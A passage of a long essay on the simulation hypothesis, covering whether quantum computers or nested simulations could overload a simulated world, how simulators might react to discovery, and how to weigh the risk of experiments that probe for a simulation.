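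This version would run extremely slowly, even on the fastest computer that known physics seems to permit. Vazza took that computer to be a black hole, here with a radius of about a billionth of a metre, which could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on each bit. Following the neutrino across so fine a grid takes more than 10³¹ time steps for each simulated second, so simulating one second on Earth would take the black hole between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza's paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but it is converted from 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds, which is 1.3 million years.) When Vazza tried far longer steps, equal to the shortest interval people have measured directly, one simulated second could still take nearly three hours.

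Vazza stresses that all this assumes the simulators live under our physics. He also generated a million imaginary universes, letting six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, vary over 20 orders of magnitude. In some of these universes, with constants enormously different from ours, a low-resolution Earth could run in real time on roughly the power of one nuclear reactor. He thinks nobody can say anything useful about universes with altogether different laws. He gives the example of a conscious creature inside the game Pac-Man, which would probably measure energy in Power Pellets and would never guess that gravity exists.

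Bostrom answers that Vazza misses the point, because the simulation argument never required a comprehensive simulation. Even Vazza's low-resolution Earth computes the whole interior of the planet all the time, while a shortcut program would only have to produce the right flashes of light in a neutrino detector. Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar reply in a commentary published under Vazza's own title and summarized in the essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. Vazza had anticipated this reply. He argued that once people start doing experiments, the program must model the Earth down to very small scales to keep their shared world consistent. The essay objects that he asserts this without showing it, and the objection is right for neutrinos, because very few of them leave any trace and a program can make up those traces.

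In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds low-resolution worlds metaphysically confusing and thinks that including them undermines the simple intuition that most people who ever exist will be simulated. That may be a reason to doubt the simulation argument, but it doesn't make low-resolution worlds any harder to compute.

Vazza meant his estimates to refute the simulation hypothesis. For anyone who still gives the hypothesis some credence, the estimates make the overload problem more relevant. If simulators with physics like ours lack the computing power for full detail, any simulation they run must take shortcuts, and heavy computing inside a simulation adds to the load only if the simulation takes shortcuts.

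### A theorem that headlines misread

*Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017) proved something much narrower than news stories about it claimed that year. The stories said physicists had proved that we do not live in a simulation.

Physicists often study materials made of many interacting quantum particles with a method called quantum Monte Carlo. They rewrite the quantum problem as a weighted sum over possible configurations, then sample configurations in proportion to their weights. This works only if no weight is negative, because a probability cannot be negative. For some materials, weights are negative or complex, which is called the sign problem. A change of variables sometimes removes it. Ringel and Kovrizhin proved that for certain materials no such change can work if each new variable depends only on particles near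 one another. Their examples include materials that show most forms of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field behave collectively.

The theorem rules out one family of algorithms for one class of materials. Ringel and Kovrizhin's analysis excludes methods that use non-local changes of variables, and they call the broader task of finding an obstacle to every classical simulation "rather ill-defined." Bostrom adds that simulators could use quantum computers. Greene points out that a program need only reproduce what people observe, and the theorem does not establish how hard that is. Many readers asked Aaronson about the news, so he wrote a blog post, *Because you asked*, and stated in its full title that the simulation hypothesis has not been falsified.

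A related claim is that a classical computer would need more atoms than the universe contains just to store the state of a few hundred electrons. The essay defending Bostrom credits this claim to Ringel and Kovrizhin too, but it is a much older and more general observation about the size of quantum states. It is a better reason to think human technology could strain a simulation.

### What a quantum computer would demand

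A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. A complete description of *n* qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers, so each added qubit doubles its length. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Katz and Kotler (2026), in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, treat a computation on *n* logical qubits as equivalent to at least 2ⁿ classical operations. They ask when that number becomes too large for any classical machinery that might underlie known physics.

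They imagine a laboratory of 1,000 cubic metres that runs for a year, with hidden computing elements packed into it as tightly as the Planck scale allows. Each element occupies a cube one Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) on a side. It performs one operation per Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), which is how long light takes to cross the cube. The laboratory's capacity is then

1 / (Planck length³ × Planck time) ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴⁷ operations per cubic metre per second.

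Multiplying by 1,000 cubic metres and by the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁵⁸ operations. Since 2⁵²⁵ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵⁸, a quantum computer with 525 logical qubits would nearly reach the limit of the machine running the simulation, and one with 526 would exceed it.

Because every qubit doubles the demand on the machinery, giving it far more resources raises the threshold only a little. A laboratory a million times larger would raise it by only 20 qubits. If the machinery could draw on every region of space that might have influenced the laboratory since the Big Bang, the threshold would be 806 qubits. Katz and Kotler also consider elements that take direct input from every earlier operation, counting each connection as an operation. The laboratory's total number of operations is then half the square of the earlier figure, which puts the threshold at 1,050 qubits. The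 same arrangement across the observable universe and its whole history gives a threshold of 1,609. They expect the quantum computers now planned for breaking 2,048-bit RSA, a common form of encryption, to exceed even that.

Nobody is close to overloading a simulation with a quantum computer yet. As of April 2026, experiments had used up to a few dozen logical qubits. Describing a general state of 48 qubits takes 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, numbers. By Bostrom's low estimate, simulating one human brain for three seconds takes roughly that many operations.

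Katz and Kotler target theories in which nature follows classical rules at the Planck scale, such as the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's proposal that quantum mechanics rests on a cellular automaton. Applying their reasoning to simulators is an inference, and the thresholds would change because the simulators' computer would be outside our space, so the number of Planck-sized cubes in a laboratory here would not limit it. If that computer is classical, its work would still double with each added qubit. Bostrom's planet-mass machine could perform about 3 × 10⁴⁹ operations in a year, or roughly 2¹⁶⁴. By Katz and Kotler's count, a computation on 165 logical qubits would take it more than a year.

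The 525-qubit figure would apply directly to a full-detail simulation whose classical program performs one operation per Planck-sized cube per Planck time. A large quantum computer inside such a simulation would stop giving the answers quantum mechanics predicts, but the program would not crash, because its workload would not change. Katz and Kotler note that repeated failures to build these computers, with no apparent technical cause, might be the first sign of a limit to quantum mechanics. The failures could also be a sign of a simulation, though a hard engineering problem would look much the same for a long time.

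Simulators could avoid the exponential growth in computation in several ways. With a quantum computer, they could use roughly one logical qubit for each of ours, so their workload would grow in proportion to the size of our machines. Their physics might allow kinds of computing that ours does not. They might also know a more efficient algorithm. Katz and Kotler concede that 2ⁿ could greatly overstate how much computation the hidden machinery needs, because classical methods already factor numbers far more efficiently than that.

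The simulators could instead fake the output. Bostrom suggests that they could alter instrument readings and data files if necessary. Answers that people can check are harder to fake. Anyone can multiply two factors and see whether they give the original number, so simulators who want a factoring machine to seem to work must find the right factors. They could do so easily for RSA, which weakens the test. The usual formula for the number field sieve, a classical factoring method, gives on the order of 10³⁵ operations for a 2,048-bit number, which Bostrom's planet-mass computer would finish in less than a millionth of a second.

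Katz and Kotler reply that an imitation would have to reproduce every step of the quantum algorithm as well as the answer, since engineers test the memory, the gates and parts of the program along the way. This makes faking harder, but simulators who can see which measurements the engineers will make need to prepare only those. Comparing the computer's prediction for a molecule with a measurement of the real molecule would not expose the simulators, because they would supply both. The hardest case to fake would be a problem that is hard for every classical method but has an answer people can check by arithmetic. If our world is a shortcut simulation on a classical computer, a large quantum computer working on such problems is the most plausible way for a single machine to overload it.

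### Simulations inside simulations

Greene sees a different danger in nested simulations. If you used your computer to simulate yourself working at that same computer, the simulated computer would have to run a simulation too, which would contain another computer, and so on, and the program would never finish. Greene calls this the hanging problem, and he expects simulators to encounter it if they let the inhabitants of their ancestor simulations run ancestor simulations of their own.

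Programmers today normally have the system kill a program that loops forever or uses up its resources. The program could modify itself instead, but they consider it simpler and safer to stop it and start again. Greene admits that advanced programmers may not do the same. He adds that nested simulations would be a nuisance even without an infinite loop, because a simulated world that runs its own simulations takes up so much of the machine that the simulators could not run many such worlds at once.

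Simulations nested inside our world need not make the simulators' computer hang, because a computer with fixed hardware performs a fixed number of operations per second, whatever program it runs. Suppose the simulators devote a tenth of their machine's power to the computers inside our world. If we use a tenth of that share for a nested simulation, it gets a hundredth of the machine's power, and a simulation inside that one might get a thousandth. Our computers and everything nested in them still use only a tenth, however deep the nesting goes. Each level runs more slowly or more crudely than the one above it. Software engineers already run virtual computers inside virtual computers without trouble. But the simulators could never finish if they insisted on computing every nested history to its end.

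Greene's critics ask why his argument doesn't apply to all technology, since a growing population or a base on another planet also gives the program more to compute, and nobody proposes to stop those. He answers by distinguishing bounded from unbounded demands. A huge computer that proves theorems, or even simulates billions of blissful people, needs a finite amount of computation that the simulators could predict in principle. But ancestor simulations that contain ancestor simulations have no natural stopping point, so somebody has to impose one, and the simplest way is termination.

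But a bounded demand for computation can still far exceed what the simulators have. A computation on 600 logical qubits is bounded and predictable, but it might take 2⁶⁰⁰ operations on a classical computer. An unbounded demand can use only the hardware that people build. Simulators with limited computing power would care more about the size of the next demand than about whether the demands ever end. Greene's distinction makes more sense as a point about incentives. People who want ancestor simulations may want a great many of them and keep building machines to run them, and Turchin and colleagues expect a newly created superintelligence to do this faster than anyone else.

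Bostrom thinks simulators would cap the growth. In that case, unless the basement level allows infinite computation, most civilizations would be what he calls leaf nodes of the simulation tree, meaning they are simulated but never run real ancestor simulations.

A failure at any level above a nested world can also end it. If each level has a 1% chance of stopping in a given year, a world with ten levels above it has about a 10% chance of being cut off that year. Turchin and colleagues point out that this risk is partly offset because simulated time often runs faster than the host's time. If each level ran a thousand times faster than the one above, a world two levels below base reality would go through a million years for every year there, so its risk per year of its own history would be tiny. But an overloaded simulation would run slowly, which would shrink or reverse the offset.

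### What a slowdown looks like from inside

A simulation with too much to compute could slow down, although most discussions of overload assume it must stop. Its inhabitants would not notice the slowdown, just as they would not notice a pause. If they switched on a vast computer, the simulators might wait a month for the next simulated second, but to the inhabitants that second would feel like any other.

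This is the best general reply to the overload argument, and it also weakens Vazza's case. He calls a million years of computing per simulated second absurd, but only the simulators would experience those years. Even at the faster of his two computing speeds, though, simulating a century of Earth's history would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years, some 300,000 times the present age of the universe. A black hole of that size would last long enough to finish the computation, but the simulators might die out first.

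Running a simulation more slowly can make up for a lack of computing speed, but not for a lack of memory, unless the program can trade memory for time. A classical machine simulating a quantum computer can make this trade by adding up the possible paths of the calculation one after another, which needs very little memory but takes exponentially long. At 10⁴² operations per second, 2⁵²⁵ operations would take more than 10¹⁰⁸ years. People inside the simulation could not tell such a stall from termination, because in both cases they would never experience a next moment.

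Slowing a simulation down doesn't lower the minimum energy it needs, because erasing each bit takes at least a certain amount of energy however fast the program runs. Turchin and colleagues mention reversible computing, which avoids most erasure and might let a simulation run indefinitely on a fixed supply of energy. Vazza replies that correcting errors always involves some erasure. The simulators may also have reasons to hurry. They might want results within their lifetimes, or they might take part in the simulation, as a player does in a game, and would notice the lag immediately.

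Overload is dangerous mainly when the simulators have little computer memory, when they are impatient, or when the extra demand grows exponentially. A large number of ordinary processors seems more likely to slow the simulation than to crash it.

### Crashes that nobody planned

A simulation might also fail if people create a condition that its code cannot handle, most obviously in a particle collider. But natural collisions already reach higher energies than colliders do. A proton arriving from space with 10²⁰ electronvolts hits a proton in the air with about 30 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. If the program computes those impacts in full, colliders don't require it to handle anything new.

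This reassurance is weaker in a shortcut simulation. The program may have skipped nearly all of those impacts and generated only the few readings that detectors picked up, whereas a collider records billions of collisions in great detail. Some laboratory conditions may also have no natural counterpart. Physicists cool atoms to temperatures far below any they have found in space, and a large quantum computer would hold an arrangement of matter that probably occurs nowhere else. Han's proposed search for bugs in physical law would produce such conditions on purpose.

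If the simulation has fatal bugs left, new experiments are more likely to trigger them than familiar events such as thunderstorms. The world has been through a great many thunderstorms, and any fault that common events could trigger would probably have caused a crash by now. In ordinary software, too, the bugs that survive years of use tend to be in situations that no user has yet tried. The standard objection to singling out experiments is that a program poor enough to fail when someone measures a cosmic ray too carefully could just as well fail during a thunderstorm. That is true of a program with faults scattered at random, but the faults left in a long-running simulation are probably concentrated in untested conditions.

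That makes an experiment riskier than a thunderstorm, but the risk may still be small. Turchin and colleagues expect attentive simulators to remove most bugs in early runs, or to rewind and correct those that remain. If they run many similar histories, the same kind of collider will appear in thousands of them, and the first crash will alert the simulators to the problem. Bugs would build up mainly in simulations that nobody maintains, either because their makers lost interest or because the computation arose by chance and never had a maker.

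Turchin and colleagues also speculate that a failing simulation might not vanish all at once. Parts of a computer keep working for some milliseconds after the power goes out. If simulated time runs fast enough, the inhabitants could experience those milliseconds as years, and they might see the stars disappear first. But for one millisecond to last a year, the simulation would have to run about 30 billion times faster than its host, and a simulation that failed from overload is unlikely to be running that fast.

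## How simulators might respond to being discovered

A discovery can end a simulated world only if someone outside notices, objects, and would rather stop the simulation than fix it, whereas a crash can do so without anyone deciding to end it.

### Why a discovery might spoil the data

Greene gives the fullest argument that simulators might do this, and it concerns research simulations. For example, simulators who wanted to learn how world wars affect political systems could use a simulation only if it resembled something that could have happened in the unsimulated world.

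Greene argues that simulators might not repair a simulation whose inhabitants are about to run simulations of their own. They could change the simulated laws of physics so that the necessary computers don't work, or change people's minds so that nobody wants to build them. But then they would be studying a world unlike their own, which Greene calls the relevance problem. This would be especially damaging if they wanted to learn what people believe and do.

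Greene then applies the same reasoning to discovery. Unsimulated people could never prove that they were simulated, so if simulated people do and it changes the course of their history, what happens afterward is poor evidence of what unsimulated people would have done. The simulators might as well stop the simulation and use its computing power for another, which Greene expects to be simpler than repairing it.

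A discovery would not spoil data the simulators had already collected. If they wanted to know what caused the First World War, they would have their answer by 1914, and a discovery by physicists a century later could not change it. A study of political systems would suffer, because it needs data from the later decades.

The argument also depends on how likely we are to be in a research simulation. Greene reasons that research takes a vast number of runs while entertainment takes only one or a few, so we should be at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment. This reasoning leaves out how many customers might want entertainment simulations. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Hanson (2001) suggested that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations would be made for stories and entertainment, such as a party at the turn of the millennium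 simulated for a single guest. If a billion people ordered one such simulation each, these would outnumber the runs from a thousand research projects with a hundred thousand runs each by ten to one.

Simulators who want entertainment may not mind being discovered. The essay *Our Reality* imagines that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips is running our world for research. It argues that such a simulator would use computing power to keep our beliefs like those of unsimulated people, whereas simulators who wanted entertainment would care much less about this. Commercial simulators might care only about their customers. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2023) considers simulations run as paid services or as platforms for other businesses, and notes that a dissatisfied operator could shut one down or redesign it and restart it under different rules.

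The one exception Greene allows is a simulation built to study discovery. Even there, the inhabitants might not be safe for long, because the simulators could end the simulation once they had recorded the aftermath. Saad (2023) makes a similar point in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* about games, which may end when somebody wins.

### Simulators who are simulated themselves

The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) answered Greene in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* with a series of replies, each meant to work even if the earlier ones fail. They first argue that simulators may live in a simulation themselves, and so need not care only about unsimulated history. Simulators who knew or suspected that they were simulated would be very interested in a world whose inhabitants discover the same about themselves. They might even shut down worlds where discovery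 seemed unlikely.

The chance that our simulators live at the basement level depends on how many layers of reality there are. If there are *n* layers, including the basement, then *n* − 1 are simulated, and only one of those is run directly from the basement. If we are equally likely to be in any simulated layer, the chance is 1/(*n* − 1). It is 100% with two layers, one half with three and one ninth with ten.

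These odds assume that we are equally likely to be in any simulated layer, but Turchin and colleagues note that the number of worlds could multiply with each layer down. If the basement civilization runs a thousand simulations and each of those runs a thousand more, the upper simulated layer has a thousand worlds and the lower one has a million. The chance that our simulators live at the basement level is then about 0.1%, even though there are only three layers, including the basement.

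If simulators limit nesting, as Bostrom expects, most simulated worlds may be run directly by the basement civilization. Suppose that civilization runs a million simulations and lets one in a thousand of them run ten of its own. That adds only 10,000 nested worlds, so the basement civilization runs about 99% of all simulated worlds. We therefore can't infer much from the number of layers without knowing how many worlds each contains.

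Braddon-Mitchell and Latham could have made a stronger argument from what the simulators believe. As Bostrom pointed out, people who create ancestor simulations have strong evidence that they are simulated themselves. Simulators at the basement level have this evidence too, although they are not simulated. If they conclude that they are, they can't dismiss a discovery as something that could never happen in a world like theirs.

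This makes it more likely that the simulators would find a discovery interesting, but they might not want one in every run. They might use thousands of runs to study discovery while their historians use others to study political systems, and a discovery in one of those would ruin the historians' work. Our safety after a discovery would depend on which project our run belonged to.

### How much a discovery would change

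The simulators might instead care only about ordinary events. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham reply that a discovery would hardly affect those, so the simulators could continue studying them. People would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change. Climate scientists would have no new reason to stop studying the climate, and physicists could keep their theories while accepting that something else lay underneath. Greene agrees that ordinary beliefs, such as "I have hands", would still be true.

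Braddon-Mitchell and Latham doubt that learning somebody made the world would weaken people's sense that they control their own lives, since many people already believe in a creator. They also mention early data, collected by one of them, suggesting that the idea of other agents controlling the world has very little effect on people's sense of free will. They put little weight on these data, but few other claims in this debate are supported by any data.

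Much of this reply is about how people ought to react, as is Bostrom's remark that living in a simulation should not make us "go crazy" or stop us from going about our business. But Greene's argument depends on how people would actually react, and Braddon-Mitchell and Latham concede that people often change their behavior without good reason. Belief in a creator, for example, has shaped laws and started wars. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham answer that the culture surrounding a religion may explain much of this, but a culture could also form around a proven simulation.

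People would also learn from a proof that someone might be watching them and might be able to switch them off. *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, mentions the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being studied. Hanson's advice to people who might be simulated includes living more for today, caring less about the future of humanity and being more entertaining. If even a tenth of the population followed it, savings and politics would probably change enough to matter to an economic historian. So the reply, which works well for the emus, works much less well for research on economies or governments.

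Small changes might not matter, though, even if they grew over time. One unusual history does little harm when there are so many runs to compare. A discovery that happened in every run would do much more harm, because it would bias all the results in the same way. A flaw in the program that all the runs share could cause such a discovery. Stopping our world would leave the flaw in all the others, so the simulators would have a strong reason to fix the program.

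### False discoveries at the basement level

Even if a discovery would greatly change history, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham think the simulators could still learn from it. People at the basement level might wrongly become convinced that they are simulated, and simulators might want to know what would happen then.

To make this argument, they distinguish three ways for a simulation probe to succeed. Take the search for a grid beneath space, and suppose that cosmic rays at the basement level show no cubic pattern:

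- The probe is *causally successful* if cosmic rays inside the simulation do arrive in a cubic pattern, even if a broken detector hides it.
- It is *apparently successful* if the instruments and charts look just as they would if the pattern were there. A badly calibrated detector could cause this at the basement level.
- It is *fully successful* if the pattern is real, the instruments show it, and physicists know both that it is there and that an unsimulated world would not have it.

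A probe can fully succeed only in a simulation. But the headlines, arguments and career changes that followed would depend on the data, and an error could produce the same data at the basement level, where the world is not simulated. Simulators could therefore learn how their own society would react to a false discovery by watching us react to a true one. Any counterfactual study has to depart from actual history somewhere, and here the departure would be a flaw in the program.

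The comparison would become less reliable with time. As other laboratories repeated the experiment, a result caused by one bad detector would usually disappear, whereas a real flaw in the simulation would keep appearing. After fifty years, people at the basement level might have forgotten the result, while people in the simulation had rebuilt their physics around it. But a false alarm can last long enough for simulators to learn a good deal about society. The gap between the muon's measured and predicted magnetism persisted for more than a decade before a better prediction closed it.

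Braddon-Mitchell and Latham conclude that a discovery would be dangerous only if every one of their arguments were mistaken. That is too strong, because the arguments are about what simulators would probably want, and ours could be an exception. As an invented example, suppose each of the three replies has a 70% chance of applying to our simulators. If the chances are independent, there is a 2.7% chance that none applies. But two of the replies rely on the simulators' being curious about discovery, so they are likely to fail together. If we count those two as one, the chance rises to 9%. (Braddon-Mitchell and Latham add that precaution can't settle the matter, since it would also warn against disappointing simulators who want a discovery.)

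### Faking, editing and rewinding

Simulators may prevent their discovery. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that they could edit the memories of witnesses, or go back a few seconds and try again. To do this, they would need to follow what everyone believes, which would also let them anticipate a measurement and prepare a harmless result. In his FAQ, Bostrom accepts Greene's point that clear evidence might lead to a shutdown, but expects simulators to be able to fake results in ways we couldn't detect.

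*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog post answering an article by Greene in the *New York Times*, argues that simulators watching closely enough to react to a discovery would know about the experiment years in advance. They would probably also have run many similar worlds, whose physicists would have thought of the same tests. The danger Greene describes therefore requires simulators who notice the result immediately but did nothing about the plan for the experiment.

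One reader of the post replied that the simulator might be more like a graduate student with hundreds of thousands of runs and no time to watch them. Such a student wouldn't stop a run because of a discovery. She would find out after the run ended and throw away the data. The dangerous case is an automatic check that stops any run that behaves strangely, without anyone looking into why. This threat is more believable than an offended simulator because programmers already use such checks.

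Greene worries about repairs that make a simulated history less like the unsimulated one, such as disabling computers or changing what people want. Faking the result of a probe would keep the two histories alike, because physicists in the unsimulated world would have found nothing. A researcher who cared about relevance would therefore have good reason to correct the reading and keep the simulation running.

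Rewinding could also take much less computation than starting again. By Bostrom's higher estimate for the brain, simulating eight billion people for a year takes about 2.5 × 10³⁴ operations, which his planet-mass computer could do in 25 billionths of a second. Restarting from 1900 would mean repeating more than a century to replace one year. Stopping the run may be simpler for the programmer, but it would waste the computation already done if the simulators still want the data. To rewind, they would need a saved copy from before the discovery, and they would have to change something, or the same discovery could happen again.

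Whether rewinding removes the hazard depends on how far back it goes. Losing a day would be like losing a day's memory after a concussion, which almost anyone would choose over death. But a long rewind erases everyone born since the saved copy was made. Another reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that it is unclear whether anyone survives even a shorter one. The simulators might consider the rewind a minor repair, but many of the people erased would never be born again, since small changes affect who meets whom and which children they have.

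Rewinding also prevents inhabitants from using their apparently uneventful history to estimate how many discoveries have already gone wrong. Nobody remembers the discarded days, so a world rewound a hundred times looks the same from inside as one never rewound. If the simulators fix the flaw and go back only a little way, the inhabitants lose far less than they would in a termination. Otherwise, people could repeatedly lose years of their lives without knowing it.

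### Repairs that leave traces

In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, the cosmologist Barrow expected simulators to be less thorough. They might not fully understand the laws of nature, and they might save effort with shortcuts, as animators do when they draw light on a lake without calculating the optics. Small errors would build up until the simulation stopped working, unless the simulators kept patching it, perhaps by updating its laws as they learned more physics or by using error-correcting codes. Barrow thought the inhabitants could notice these repairs as sudden glitches or as slow drifts in the constants of nature.

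A possible example comes from 2001, when Barrow and other astronomers reported evidence from distant quasars that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had been slightly different billions of years ago. More precise observations have not confirmed the change. Even a confirmed change would be weak evidence of repair, because some physical theories allow constants to vary without anyone adjusting them.

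Bostrom's simulators can edit memories, so they could also edit a telescope's data, and they would have no reason to leave a drifting constant for astronomers to find. The visible traces Barrow describes would suggest that someone maintains the program but pays little attention to the scientists inside it. Such simulators might not notice a discovery, or might not care. They could also cause one by accident, since a patch that corrects one error may produce an anomaly somewhere else.

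### Where discovery ranks among the dangers

Turchin and colleagues rank discovery fifth among ten causes of termination, ordered from most to least probable. Overload comes first, followed by the end of simulations built to model the arrival of advanced AI or a global catastrophe, and then accumulated glitches and viruses. The causes ranked below discovery are a completed task, an accident such as a power cut, a shutdown at a higher level, a natural end and some unknown threshold.

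They rank overload first because they think it follows from the simulation argument itself, since any simulator has limited computing power. They think a simulation is much less likely to be ended because someone inside it observes a glitch, since simulators could correct glitches. That reason for ranking discovery low is sound, but their case for overload is weaker, because a simulation with too much to compute may only slow down. The list gives no probabilities, and its categories overlap. For example, the unknown thresholds they suggest include the creation of advanced AI and the ability to think clearly about being in a simulation, which closely resemble causes they rank much higher.

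They also quote Hanson as saying that simulations tend to end when enough people inside become confident that they are simulated, but he raised this only as a possibility. He wrote that if simulations tend to end this way, people who want to live long might want to keep that confidence from spreading. Belief itself would then be dangerous, even without an experiment.

Hanson adds that a simulated world should be safe if about as many of its people suspect the truth as did in the simulators' own history. Having too few might even be a problem, because it would make the simulation inaccurate. Slate Star Codex similarly argues that people who run simulations probably think a great deal about whether they are simulated themselves. By this standard, a world that suppressed the subject could be in more danger than one that discussed it freely, though nobody inside can know how many believers the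 simulators expect.

These claims about simulators rest mainly on analogy. Greene extrapolates from current programming practice, and Hanson reasons from the kinds of simulations people make today. Barrow expects patches by analogy with home computers and error correction. A related prediction is that simulators would end a world when simulation technology became widely available in it. The philosopher Thomas (2024) describes this prediction as highly speculative in *Simulation Expectation*.

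Current practice with faulty software and equipment also gives mixed evidence about how simulators would respond. Programmers kill programs that misbehave, but they also keep backups and fix bugs. A laboratory that finds a fault in its equipment often repairs it and repeats the measurement. None of these cases involves ending billions of conscious lives, so simulators might be more reluctant to stop a run than a programmer is to close a frozen program.

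People have discussed the simulation argument for about 25 years and the world still exists, which is the closest thing we have to direct evidence. Turchin and colleagues take this as a sign that any simulators tolerate the discussion, but a weak one, because if the discussion had ended a world, nobody would be left there to observe it. It is also little evidence about the danger Greene describes, since he never thought philosophical discussion was the problem, and no experiment probing for a simulation is known to have succeeded.

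## Weighing a revealing experiment against its risk

If a discovery might end the world, perhaps physicists should not try to make it. Whether they should depends on how simulators would react, how likely an experiment is to find anything, what the finding would be worth, and how much people would lose if the world ended.

### Boring and shocking results

Greene compares a simulation probe to Russian roulette. Playing a round tests whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, which Greene calls the "boring" result, you have weak evidence that it is empty. If it fires, the "shocking" result, it was certainly loaded, but you are dead. For a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, a click lowers the probability that it is loaded from 50% to about 45%. Few people would accept a one-in-twelve chance of death to learn that.

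Greene thinks a probe involves a similar trade-off. Finding nothing unusual would be nearly worthless, since a simulation can look perfectly normal. Finding an anomaly would settle the question if physicists could first exclude new physics. The anomaly would then be either a real feature of a world that somebody built or an illusion that the program produced, and the world would be a simulation either way. So nearly all the value of a probe must come from the result that might end the world.

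Greene's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2019), a column in the *New York Times*, adds a comparison with drug trials. If patients learn who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo, the trial is pointless and the researchers have to cancel it. The comparison illustrates well how a discovery could ruin the simulators' data, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to end the simulation. Patients go on living after a trial is cancelled, but simulated people could do so only if someone kept the program running, and the comparison doesn't help us judge whether anyone would.

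The gun analogy also overstates the danger of a probe. A bullet to the head is nearly always fatal, whereas simulators might ignore a discovery or undo it. A gun owner can also open the cylinder to check whether the gun is loaded. The nearest equivalent would be a probe whose results stay secret, because the danger Greene describes comes from discoveries that change the course of history. But physicists would find it hard to keep the results secret for long, and secret results would do nobody else much good.

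### How improbable is improbable enough

Greene's argument assumes that it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is "exceedingly improbable" that the experiment would destroy us. He calls this the scientific-conduct premise, and his example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2003, before the LHC started, a safety group concluded that its collisions posed no threat. If the group had found a 1% chance of a giant implosion, or even a 0.001% chance, Greene thinks the rewards would have had to be extreme for the research to continue, and physicists would have had to prove that no safer research could provide similar benefits.

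The actual safety case for the LHC rested on how often similar collisions had already happened in nature, not on anyone's estimate of a small probability. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programs. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion. The comparison left one gap, because cosmic-ray collisions throw out their products at high speed, while a collider might produce something slow enough to stay in the Earth, such as a hypothetical microscopic black hole. To close the gap, Ellis and colleagues pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast products and have survived.

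An experiment to test whether we live in a simulation has no such safety record. If cosmic rays do arrive in a cubic pattern, they have done so for billions of years without harm. But the danger Greene describes begins when people find out they are simulated, and the history of cosmic rays is no evidence that this discovery would be safe.

Greene doesn't specify how improbable is improbable enough. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considered this question for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, which some people feared might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and called that safe. Kent multiplied the figure by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone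 would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The true risk may have been zero, but Kent argued that this upper bound alone should not have reassured anyone.

Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, under which operators must keep reducing the risk of a serious accident until it falls below one in a million per year. Such an accident might kill about five people. Applying the same tolerance to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly accepted a much higher limit, saying he would have called off the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the project, suggested that Compton had made the number up.

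Nobody could show that a simulation probe meets Kent's standard. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that a calculated risk is accurate only if the argument behind it is sound. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the one in a billion figure offers little reassurance. Arguments about what simulators want are far less reliable than arguments about particle collisions, so they can't support a figure like 10⁻¹⁵.

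But nobody could show that a general election meets the standard either, since simulators might dislike the result. If the premise limited the total risk from unknown simulators, it would forbid everything people do. Kent concedes that a risk policy nobody can apply consistently would need rethinking. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 defense of acting on unlikely catastrophes, makes the related point that doing nothing is one option among others, so people facing a choice have to work with rough probabilities. They can usefully ask how much riskier the probe would make the world.

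### A formula for the added risk

As an illustration, suppose that

added risk = *c* × *r* × (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

Here *c* is the credence that the world is a simulation, and *r* is the chance that the probe reveals the simulation if there is one. The last factor is the difference between *t*₁, the chance that the simulators end the world within, say, ten years if the probe reveals the truth, and *t*₀, the same chance if it doesn't. The formula leaves out the separate danger that a probe might crash the program.

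If *c* is one third, *r* is one in a thousand and the difference is one in ten, the added risk is 1/3 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 30,000 (about 0.003%). The value for *c* is Greene's reading of Bostrom, and the other two are invented. The added risk is about three times the 0.001% at which Greene would demand extreme rewards from a collider. If termination counts as the death of all eight billion people now alive, the added risk amounts to about 270,000 expected deaths.

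People who are surer that the world is a simulation should estimate a higher risk. Greene's column quotes the physicist George Smoot, who put the ratio of simulated to real people as high as 10¹² to 1 and said that physics can prove we are simulated. With *c* close to 1, the same probe carries a risk of 0.01%. Greene remarks that the people most eager to run these experiments should be the most worried about them.

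The first two factors can make the risk larger or smaller, but only the last can make it negative. The following illustration keeps *c* and *r* as before:

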